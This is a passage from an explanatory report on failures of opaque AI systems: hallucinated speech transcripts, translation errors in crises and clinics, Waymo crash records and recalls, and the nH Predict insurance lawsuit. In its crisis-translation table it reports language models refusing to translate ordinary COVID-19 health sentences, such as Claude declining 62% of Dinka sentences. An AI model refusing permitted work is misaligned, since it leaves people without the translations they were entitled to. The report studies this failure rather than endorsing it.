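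A network trained to write nothing when nobody is speaking can also miss real speech. The Malay version of Whisper that looped was also trained on recordings without speech. It wrote words for 17% of Zolkepli's 42 clips of quiet room sound, compared with 62% for large-v3. But it recovered only 41% of phrases such as "thank you for watching" when a voice actually said them, compared with 70% for large-v3, and it wrote nothing for 58% of clips with repeated words.

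Zolkepli collected the phrases Whisper tends to invent, had a computer voice speak them, and trained the network on these clips as well as on noise. He trained 33 pairs of networks that differed only in whether they received the spoken phrases. In 31 pairs, the network that received them wrote words less often for real recordings without speech, and in 32 it recovered more of the spoken phrases. His best network wrote words for 2.4% of the room-sound clips and recovered 83% of the phrases. It still wrote words for 48% of real recordings without speech, and its average error rate over 58 languages was higher than before.

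Whisper's safeguards can also be lost depending on the software a company uses to run it. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for running large networks, does not offer the settings that Whisper normally uses to discard doubtful text. An engineer who switches to vLLM to save money may therefore change the failure rate even though the model's weights stay the same.

### Newer systems and medical notes

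Several newer networks have lower word error rates than Whisper. NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2 averages 8.1% across 25 languages, compared with 9.9% for Whisper large-v3. NVIDIA added recordings without speech to the model's training data to reduce invented text. For the reasons above, the lower error rate alone doesn't show that this worked.

Some newer networks were also trained on transcripts that Whisper produced. Their developers first filtered out the obvious cases of invented text. Zolkepli argues that this hides the problem without solving it, because the new network is never trained on noisy clips whose correct transcript is blank. This is plausible, but he did not test these networks. Distil-Whisper's developers found that it was less prone than Whisper to inventing text on long recordings.

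*CrisperWhisper* (2024) provides more direct evidence about the people most affected. Its developers tested a modified version of Whisper on the AphasiaBank recordings in which Koenecke's team had found invented text. The modified version invented nothing harmful, but it got stuck repeating itself on 10 recordings. The developers removed the repetitions by deleting words timed at less than a twentieth of a second. The result is encouraging, but the test used only recordings where the original network had failed, so it can't reveal new failures on recordings where that network had succeeded.

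Hospitals began using Whisper without waiting for these repairs. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla, and that the tool had transcribed an estimated seven million medical visits. Nabla said it knew that Whisper could hallucinate and was working on the problem. The tool deleted the original recordings for data safety, so a doctor who later doubted a note could not check it against the audio.

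No one can calculate the number of false notes from the AphasiaBank results, because medical visits differ from those recordings and Nabla had adapted the network. But even a low rate of inventions per clip can affect many patients. If 1% of clips contained an invention and a 15-minute visit consisted of 30 independent clips, the chance of at least one invention per visit would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. If 38% of inventions were harmful, the chance of at least one harmful invention per visit would be about 11%.

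Most of the repairs would not have helped Silva. A voice detector would have kept the recording because her doctor was speaking. A filter that deletes stock phrases such as "subtitles by" would have missed *com dor cervical prévia* ("with previous neck pain"), which is not on any list of such phrases and can't safely be added to one, because a doctor might really say it.

### From babble to plausible additions

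Researchers noticed a similar problem in translation several years before Whisper. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Lee and colleagues inserted a single extra word into sentences that a network had translated well, and some of the new translations were unrelated to the original sentences. A simple search could find such cases, and several common network designs had the same weakness. Training the networks on altered sentences made these failures much less frequent.

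In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt investigated why translation networks hallucinate. They found that a network was especially likely to produce nonsense when given a slightly changed version of a sentence it had memorised in training. They also linked invented translations of unaltered sentences to training data that paired sentences with translations of other sentences. This resembles Whisper's exposure to silence paired with subtitles, and engineers can look for such mismatches before they train a network.

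Many of these early failures were easy to see, because the network repeated a word dozens of times or produced nonsense. Large language models, which many people now use for translation, make subtler additions. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe examples from Language Weaver, the translation business where they work. An English sentence mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program". The Dutch translation was fluent and accurate, except that it attributed the programme to North Korea, which the sentence did not name. The guess may well have been right, but a reader of the Dutch text would not know it was a guess.

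Vasileva and Sim sort additions by how far they depart from the source. The most extreme are endless repetitions and texts with almost no connection to the original, including refusals to translate. Fluent translations with only a word or two added depart the least and are the hardest to detect. Their company's quality-checking network sometimes rated such translations as good when human translators rated them lower. They also tried a program that matches each word of the translation to a word in the source. To avoid constant false alarms, it only flags runs of at least two or three unmatched words, so it would miss an added "not". It also has trouble with helpful additions, such as when a translator spells out an abbreviation.

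Vasileva and Sim cite a comparison by Guerreiro and colleagues in which a low probability for the whole translation was the best sign that an older translation network had invented text. In Whisper, however, an invented sentence can have a high probability, as the "thanks for watching" example showed. An insurer that uses both kinds of network can't assume that one probability threshold will work for both.

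### Detecting critical errors

Other researchers check whether a translation changes the meaning in a way that matters, for example by reversing a negative, changing a number or naming the wrong person. They call this critical-error detection. A detector takes the source sentence and the translation and outputs either "error" or "no error".

Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested such detectors on translations from English to German. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that guesses at random. If TP is the number of errors it catches, FN the number it misses, TN the number of good translations it accepts and FP the number of false alarms, the coefficient is

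(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

GPT-4o-mini, trained on about 170,000 examples to detect translation errors, scored 0.94 on a test set that included artificially created errors, 0.92 on a second set and 0.51 on a third, which contained subtler changes of meaning. Of the 1,000 translations in the third set, 300 were bad. A detector that caught 195 of them and wrongly flagged 105 good ones would score about 0.51. A company that tested its detector only on the first set would greatly overestimate how many subtle errors it catches.

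Many hospitals and law firms can't send confidential text to an outside company, so they may want a small error detector that runs on their own computers. In *How Small Can You Go?* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025), the smallest models, with fewer than 0.6 billion weights, tended to miss wrong names and numbers, which are the errors that matter in a prescription. Models with one to two billion weights did better, but the best scored only 0.39 on the set with subtle errors.

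### Translation in a crisis

English and German are among the easiest languages to test, because computers have plenty of text to learn from. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) used 2,100 sentences related to COVID-19 to compare Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, three GPT models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 across 36 languages other than English. They called a system usable for a language if it scored at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on a related score that also compares letters.

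For widely spoken languages such as Spanish, Hindi and Swahili, at least one system was usable in each direction, to and from English. The results were much worse for the languages that aid organisations had marked as priorities, most of them African or Asian. About half of these had a usable system for translation into English, but only Lingala and Khmer had one for translation from English. A health ministry might therefore understand a message from a village but be unable to send a reliable reply.

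The language models also failed in ways that the scores don't distinguish, and some are much easier to notice than others.

| Failure | Example | Could an English-speaking aid worker notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Claude declined to translate 62% of the sentences from Dinka | Yes |
| Blank output | Gemini returned nothing for 79% of the sentences into Kanuri | Yes |
| Blocked output | A content filter withheld 27% of GPT-5.4's translations from Lingala | Yes |
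| Repetition | GPT-4o and Claude repeated short strings in Nigerian Fulfulde | Usually |
| Wrong language | GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote Sorani Kurdish instead of Kurmanji | Only if they recognised the script |
| Hallucination | Models added racist, violent or possibly misleading content, mostly in languages with little training text | Often not |

A refusal is inconvenient, but the user then knows to find a human translator. Claude's frequent refusals in Dinka were therefore safer than fluent but invented translations would have been, though both count as failures in the scores. Bansal and colleagues could not tell whether the content filter was reacting to harmless medical sentences or to hateful text the model had invented.

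The quality of a service can also change without notice. Google's BLEU score for translation from Somali into English fell from 37.6 in 2023 to 20.0 in 2025, then rose to about 39 in 2026. On Google's own scale, the fall was from an understandable translation to one that barely gives the gist. An aid group that tested the service in 2023 and relied on it in 2025 would have had no reason to expect the drop.

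Four people checked the automatic scores only for translation into English, the easier direction. They rated samples from seven combinations of system and language, and their ratings agreed closely with the scores. Some systems may also have been trained on the test sentences. Google scored 59 when it translated medical research articles, many of which are public, into Spanish, and 39 on conversations between patients and medical staff, which are not public. The conversations may be harder to translate, and there were only 104 such sentences, but the lower score is probably a better guide to how well Google translates in a clinic.

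### Discharge instructions and an arrest

In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate…* (2019), Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues had bilingual reviewers judge Google Translate's Spanish and Chinese translations of 100 sets of emergency department discharge instructions, which contained 647 sentences. The translations were accurate for 92% of the sentences in Spanish and 81% in Chinese. The reviewers judged that 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could cause significant harm.

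In one case, the English instructions told a patient to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, because the level was too high. The Chinese version told the patient to stop taking soybeans, so a patient who followed it would have kept taking the drug. The average set of instructions had six or seven sentences, so if the harmful errors had been independent, about 40% of Chinese-speaking patients would have received at least one. Machine translation has changed a good deal since 2019, so these rates should not be applied to current systems. The study's method remains useful because the reviewers judged each sentence by what a patient might do after reading it.

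In October 2017, a translation error led Israeli police to arrest a Palestinian construction worker in Beitar Illit, a settlement in the West Bank. The newspaper Haaretz reported that he had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The police questioned him for several hours and released him when they realised the mistake, and Facebook apologised.

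The picture of a bulldozer made the network's mistranslated caption believable, because attackers had used bulldozers before and the officers feared another such attack. The officers could have seen the original caption on the same page, but they could not read it.

### Who bears the failures and who can notice them

In both fields, auditors have made broad risks easier to predict than individual mistakes. An engineer can now expect Whisper to have trouble with long pauses and translation systems to have trouble with Dinka. Someone who buys a speech network can test it on silence, and an aid group can hire translators for the languages with the lowest scores. But small changes to fluent sentences remain hard to predict, even in languages where average quality is high.

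Engineers can check for invented text more easily in speech recognition than in machine translation. The correct transcript of a silent recording is blank, so a computer can check hundreds of thousands of silent clips without human help. A sentence can have many good translations, so someone who knows both languages has to judge them. The people who most need audits of translation systems often speak languages with few available reviewers.

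These errors also affect some groups more than others. People with aphasia pause more, so their transcripts contain more invented text, and they may find it harder to dispute a false note. Speakers of languages with little written text online get worse translations. Bansal's group cites a study of natural disasters from 1995 to 2022, which found that epidemics and similar events made up 32% of disasters in Africa, compared with about 11% worldwide. By the group's measure, Arabic, Swahili and Lingala were the only African languages tested that had usable translation in both directions.

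Readers of the output usually can't correct for these errors, because a fluent decoder gives a false sentence the same grammar and tone as a true one. They can find the mistake only by going back to the source. At Silva's insurer, even a colleague who knew Portuguese but had only the transcript would have confirmed that the English translation was correct. Either Silva or her doctor could have spotted the false statement at once, but the insurer decided without showing them the transcript.

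## Crash records and defect investigations of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars leave a fuller record of their failures in everyday use than speech or translation systems do. US companies must report their cars' crashes to the government, and one of them, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars have driven. These cars use an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, such as particular cities and kinds of weather.

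Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. They have also repeated the same mistake many times within weeks, and in one case seven times in a day, before Waymo found and fixed the cause.

### Waymo's average record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had, regardless of fault, with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

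| Type of crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury when two vehicles collide at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury in a rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | −48% |

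The figure for serious crashes is the least certain because it is based on only three crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run average over this distance is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. The true reduction could therefore be anywhere from 85% to 99%, which would be a large improvement even at the low end.

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed version of this comparison in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles. Jang (2026) notes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that the largest reduction they found was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. In the newer figures, junction crashes also account for nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes.

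### Building a human benchmark

The human estimate comes from police reports and state traffic counts, which Waymo has to adjust to make the comparison fair. Police databases count crashes, most of which involve more than one vehicle. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles, even though each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that also crashes after 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as those drivers, despite having the same record. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile for both robotaxis and human drivers.

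The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Dividing the police figure by 0.68 to correct for this raises the estimated reduction in injury crashes from about 74% to 82%. Waymo does not make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are on those measures.

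The biggest adjustment is for location. If sᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in area i, and hᵢ is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

B = Σ sᵢ × hᵢ

In a hypothetical city, human drivers have eight injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. They drive a fifth of their miles downtown, so their average is 3.2. A robotaxi company that drives four fifths of its miles downtown would average 6.8 if its cars were as safe as human drivers. If its cars average 3.2 instead, a simple comparison would show no benefit, but a comparison adjusted for where the cars drive would show a reduction of more than half.

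### Insurance claims and outside researchers

Researchers at Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare its cars with human drivers using liability claims instead of police reports. Liability claims are those that other people make against a driver's insurance, so they reflect responsibility better than a count of all crashes does. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, so Waymo's advantage can't come mainly from having newer cars.

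Waymo was involved in all of this work. The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 977 incidents that several companies had reported for 2021 to 2024. They removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of them to the police. The share was this high because the companies had to include even trivial bumps in their reports.

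Of the crashes that passed this test, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Teoh's group still relied on Waymo for the mileage and most of the information about each crash.

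The results for individual cities agree less well. Waymo reports a larger reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). Teoh's group found the opposite for all police-reportable crashes, with a reduction of 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix. Much of the disagreement comes from the human crash rates used for comparison. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh's group used 1.27. Their figure covers a wider area that includes Oakland, and they did not correct it for unreported crashes. Both methods are defensible, so the evidence for an improvement over human drivers is much stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

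Categories with few crashes are even less informative. Teoh's group found a crash rate with cyclists 19% higher than human drivers', but this estimate came from three crashes and was compatible with anything from a 62% reduction to almost four times the human rate. Waymo's newer and larger dataset shows 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

Robotaxi crashes also injure fewer people because the cars often travel empty, which has nothing to do with driving skill. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was inside the Waymo car. Jang examined reports from all companies and found that 28% of driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of human ones. Among driverless cars with somebody inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. This doesn't undermine the reduction in crashes themselves, and people in the street also benefit if an empty car avoids hitting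 them.

### What the averages leave open

Deaths are too rare for a reliable comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers. Human drivers would have about three deaths over 271.3 million miles at the 2013 national rate that Kalra and Paddock used to calculate how many miles a safety test would need. A self-driving fleet could have none or five over the same distance, largely by luck. Waymo acknowledges that it doesn't yet have enough miles for this comparison, and it reports deaths together with serious injuries.

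The human benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so it is the right comparison for predicting what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. A parent choosing between a robotaxi and a careful, sober driver would need a different benchmark, which researchers can't easily calculate because nobody records how many miles sober people drive.

Waymo's comparison covers streets in cities that get little snow and leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven relatively little. It also pools the miles of every software version since the service began. Waymo defends this as normal practice in road safety research and points out that splitting the miles would make each estimate less certain. But a passenger rides with only one version. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*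 that the safety record from earlier miles may belong to different software. The school-bus case gives his objection a good deal of support.

### Cars that drove past school buses

The best-known earlier investigations concerned single crashes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected her several seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the road after another vehicle threw her into its path. Teoh's group write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. Waymo's school-bus failures injured nobody but happened repeatedly.

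When a US school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. In Texas, other drivers must stop and wait until the bus turns off these signals. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of what went wrong. Waymo's cars had long included features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions.

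The new predictions interacted badly with the old features. A car would correctly slow down or stop for a school bus. Its software would then determine that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the path while the stop arm was still out. The old features had not caused this before the release. An engineer who checked only whether the new predictions were better on average could have missed the problem, because it arose from how another part of the system used them.

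Waymo's monitoring found the first known case, on 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then drove on too early. On the same date, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. It is unclear from the filings whether these were the same event. A media report about the Atlanta car led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, the investigators thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

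During October, Waymo's engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to update the cars before its next regular release, and it updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. After the update, the cars no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying still for a school bus.

Officials in Austin doubted that this was enough. In a letter that month, Austin ISD, the local school district, counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five had happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have received the update yet, because the rollout took another 12 days. In one video, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

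The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. The district then reported another incident on 1 December, two weeks after the software update was complete, according to a Reuters story in the AI Incident Database. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service because it believed its updates had been sufficient. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, which already had the new software, so the owner had nothing left to do.

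Waymo also said in its announcement that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The recall report lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so none of these events appears in the company's crash statistics. The pedestrian figure therefore does not show whether a Waymo car would wait for a child to cross.

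### After the fix

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped as it came towards a school bus that was picking up students. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended.

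This incident involved a different sequence of events from the autumn failures, although it looked similar from the pavement. The car stopped, sent a sensible query to a human assistant and acted on the assistant's wrong answer. Correcting the conflict between the predictions and the priority features would not have prevented this. Five other vehicles also wrongly passed the bus while it was stopped. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant gave the wrong answer.

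Less than six weeks earlier, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had already asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. Investigators could therefore identify the situation and the part of the system that might fail in it, but they could not predict when or where it would fail, or what the wrong answer would be.

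In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

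Neither statement shows whether the update worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and nearly a year passed between the update and the inquiry. If there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 35 weeks of school, most would have come after the update, even though the weekly number had fallen by about 60%. But an update that removed the cause should have left almost none. Citations also undercount incidents, because somebody has to see the car and report it. The first known event in September 2025 did not lead to a citation, and the schools were closed for part of the time since March.

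The number of cases discovered depends heavily on equipment. Austin's buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, while reports from Atlanta depend on somebody noticing. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman suspects that the Austin videos show only a small fraction of the cases. He also estimates that Waymo's record around school buses has been perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, but he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure and doesn't show the calculation.

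His argument about mileage is stronger. Either the fault was old and Waymo had failed to notice or correct it over a very long distance, or it was new and the earlier miles were weak evidence about the current software. Waymo's recall report suggests that the fault was new. Its cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, the month before the software release that caused the problem. Littlewood and Strigini gave a similar warning about repaired programs, whose earlier good record can't simply be assumed to hold after the change.

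### Floods, roadworks and a power cut

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles and two generations of the driving system, going back to March 2022. The fault may therefore have been present for four years before the incident.

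A program that flags unfamiliar inputs would not necessarily have helped, because the car had detected the water but then selected the wrong action. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still working on a permanent repair and was using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Avoiding a known trigger is sensible even before the software is corrected.

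NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. Despite these changes, on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

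These 13 events took place over 38 days, an average of about one every three days. The failures were correlated, because the cars ran the same software and could meet the same closure. If they had been independent, the chance of seven or more on any given day would have been about one in 12 million. Waymo stopped the freeway trips the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June with software that recognises construction zones better and slows down when it detects a possible one.

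During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, some of Waymo's self-driving cars stood still at junctions while waiting for replies from remote human assistants. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from an assistant before going. That caution makes sense when one car meets one broken light, but nearly a third of the city had lost power, and so many cars sent requests at once that the assistants fell behind.

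Such a queue builds up even if questions arrive only slightly faster than the assistants can answer them. Suppose the assistants can answer 80 questions a minute and the cars send 100. After ten minutes, 200 questions are waiting, and a new one will wait two and a half minutes. In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, among 829 vehicles, in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and over 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in such questions and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power.

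No test of single cars at single junctions, however long, would have revealed this failure, because it appeared only when many cars needed the same small group of people.

### Safer on average, wrong in clusters

A cluster of failures like these hardly changes an average. If one of the cars that passed a school bus had seriously injured a child, the number of serious crashes in Waymo's record would have risen from three to four, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen from 95% to 93%. The average would still have been correct, but the public reaction and the company's legal costs would have been far out of proportion to a change of two percentage points.

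Human drivers also illegally pass school buses, but each makes a separate decision, and people tend to learn from being caught. Koopman reports that only 2% of the drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras do it again. Waymo's fleet behaves more like one driver in thousands of places. In the school-bus recall, the company reported that 100% of its vehicles had the defect. A citation for one car did not improve how the others drove until engineers had found the cause.

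Shared software also makes a successful repair much faster than any campaign to educate human drivers. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, and in the flood case it restricted the whole fleet on the day of the event. The harm from a cluster therefore depends on how quickly the company notices the pattern and whether the first repair covers all the causes, which it did not in the bus and roadworks cases.

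Some of these failures were easier to foresee than others. School buses, floods and roadworks are familiar driving hazards, and Waymo's engineers surely knew about all three. Koopman argues that companies should give behaviour around school buses special testing early in the design. Repeating a set of staged encounters with stopped buses after every release might well have caught the August fault, but only if the set included an encounter in which the software classified the car as blocking the way. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether it ran such tests on that release.

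### What the files leave out

NHTSA's recall form has a space for the cause of the defect, which is blank in the school-bus, flood and roadworks reports. The school-bus report explains the sequence of events in useful detail elsewhere, but the flood report describes only what the car did, and the roadworks report gives two possible reasons joined by "and/or".

NHTSA asks companies for much more information than it publishes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) explains that investigators want to know whether the car was careful enough for the time and place. They asked Waymo for its assessment of the causes, failure mechanisms and failure modes. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes all the questions but none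 of the answers. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets and the privacy of people in their videos, but withholding the answers prevents other manufacturers from learning from them.

Researchers also lack the counts they need to calculate a failure rate. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus. With that number, anyone could compare the cars before and after the update, or with human drivers. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that neither that number nor the total number of incidents behind the November inquiry is public. Even total mileage is missing for Waymo's competitors, because the law doesn't require companies to publish it. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present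 system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Companies write the crash descriptions, and Teoh's group found that nearly all contained redactions. Jang used a language model to identify from the descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only seven of them, apparently because the company's framing influenced its answers. The same framing could mislead a person who reads hundreds of these descriptions.

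The most important omission for judging opaque networks is which parts of the software learned their behaviour from data. Neural networks commonly predict what other road users will do, but the school-bus report leaves out whether a network made the wrong predictions. The features for not blocking priority vehicles could be hand-written rules, another network or a mixture. An engineer could have read hand-written rules beforehand and considered how they would apply next to a school bus, but a network might have contained no readable rules to check.

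Koopman thinks a system trained end to end would struggle with rare situations that have unusual rules, such as a stop sign on the side of a bus, but he adds that this may not be the cause here. The recalls therefore show that a complex driving system can surprise the company that built it, but not how much of the surprise came from the opacity of its networks. The NTSB's final report on the Austin incidents may help answer that. Koopman expects such reports to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

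## Court records, appeals and surveys on automated insurance decisions

Insurers don't have to report the claims they wrongly refused, whereas US companies must report their robotaxis' crashes. Outsiders learn about automated insurance decisions mainly from regulators' surveys, lawsuits and counts of appeals. Insurers answer the surveys themselves, both sides in a lawsuit make allegations that a court may take years to resolve, and the appeal counts cover only refusals that somebody contested.

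### How many insurers use machine learning

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate, has surveyed one type of insurer at a time. Of 193 car insurers in its 2022 survey, 88% used machine learning, planned to use it or planned to explore it. In 2023 the share was 70% among 194 home insurers and 58% among 161 life insurers. In a survey of 93 health insurers published in 2025, 84% said they already used machine learning. The European insurance authority, EIOPA, reported in 2024 that half of the non-life insurers and about a quarter of the life insurers it surveyed were using AI.

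Car insurers were most likely to be using or developing such models for claims (70%), followed by fraud detection (49%), pricing (27%) and underwriting (18%), which means deciding whom to cover and on what terms. Home insurers were much more likely to report using or developing them for underwriting (47%).

These figures don't separate neural networks from simpler models such as boosted trees. A company also counts as a user whether its model sorts mail or recommends refusing claims. Insurers can often do without a neural network in pricing, because interpretable models lose little accuracy. They have fewer alternatives when the input is a photograph, a recording or a doctor's letter. The surveys therefore show that machine learning is common in insurance, but not how many customers have been subject to an opaque network's decisions.

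### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known court case concerns nH Predict, a program made by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. UnitedHealth is one of the two largest providers of Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. After a hospital stay, some patients move to a skilled nursing facility for further care and therapy. The insurer decides whether to pay for admission and when to stop paying.

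The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) describes a program that compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients, then estimates the length of stay and a discharge date. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists further outputs, including the patient's likely physical progress, the help they will need at home and their risk of returning to hospital.

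An estimate like this can be long enough for most patients in a group but too short for the rest. Suppose a program forecasts 16 days of care for each of 100 patients with similar records, and 80 of them are ready to go home by then, but the other 20 need 40 days. An insurer that treated the forecast as a limit would stop paying too early for those 20, and nothing in the forecast would identify them.

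The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, saying that more days were not medically necessary. According to the complaint, his physical therapists thought he still needed intensive therapy, his appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

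The plaintiffs allege that the program, not a doctor, determined when such payments ended. They also allege that naviHealth told its staff to keep stays within 1% of the projected days, disciplined those who didn't, and refused to show patients their reports, saying the information was proprietary. The 1% figure in the complaint comes from reporting by Ross and Herman for the news site STAT. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. But if the target applied to the average over many patients, individual stays could differ greatly from the projection.

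UnitedHealth denies these allegations. In its memorandum, the company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. Only the medical directors, about 122 doctors, can refuse care, and the company says they do so under Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the program to plan for the patient's return home and to help choose the next review date.

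That last use could matter even if the company's account is correct. Suppose a doctor wrongly ends coverage in 3% of reviews of patients who still need care. The chance that such a patient is wrongly refused is 6% over two reviews and 17% over six (1 − 0.97⁶). If low forecasts led to earlier and more frequent reviews, the program would influence who lost coverage even if doctors made every refusal. No public evidence shows whether this happens.

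### What the court has decided so far

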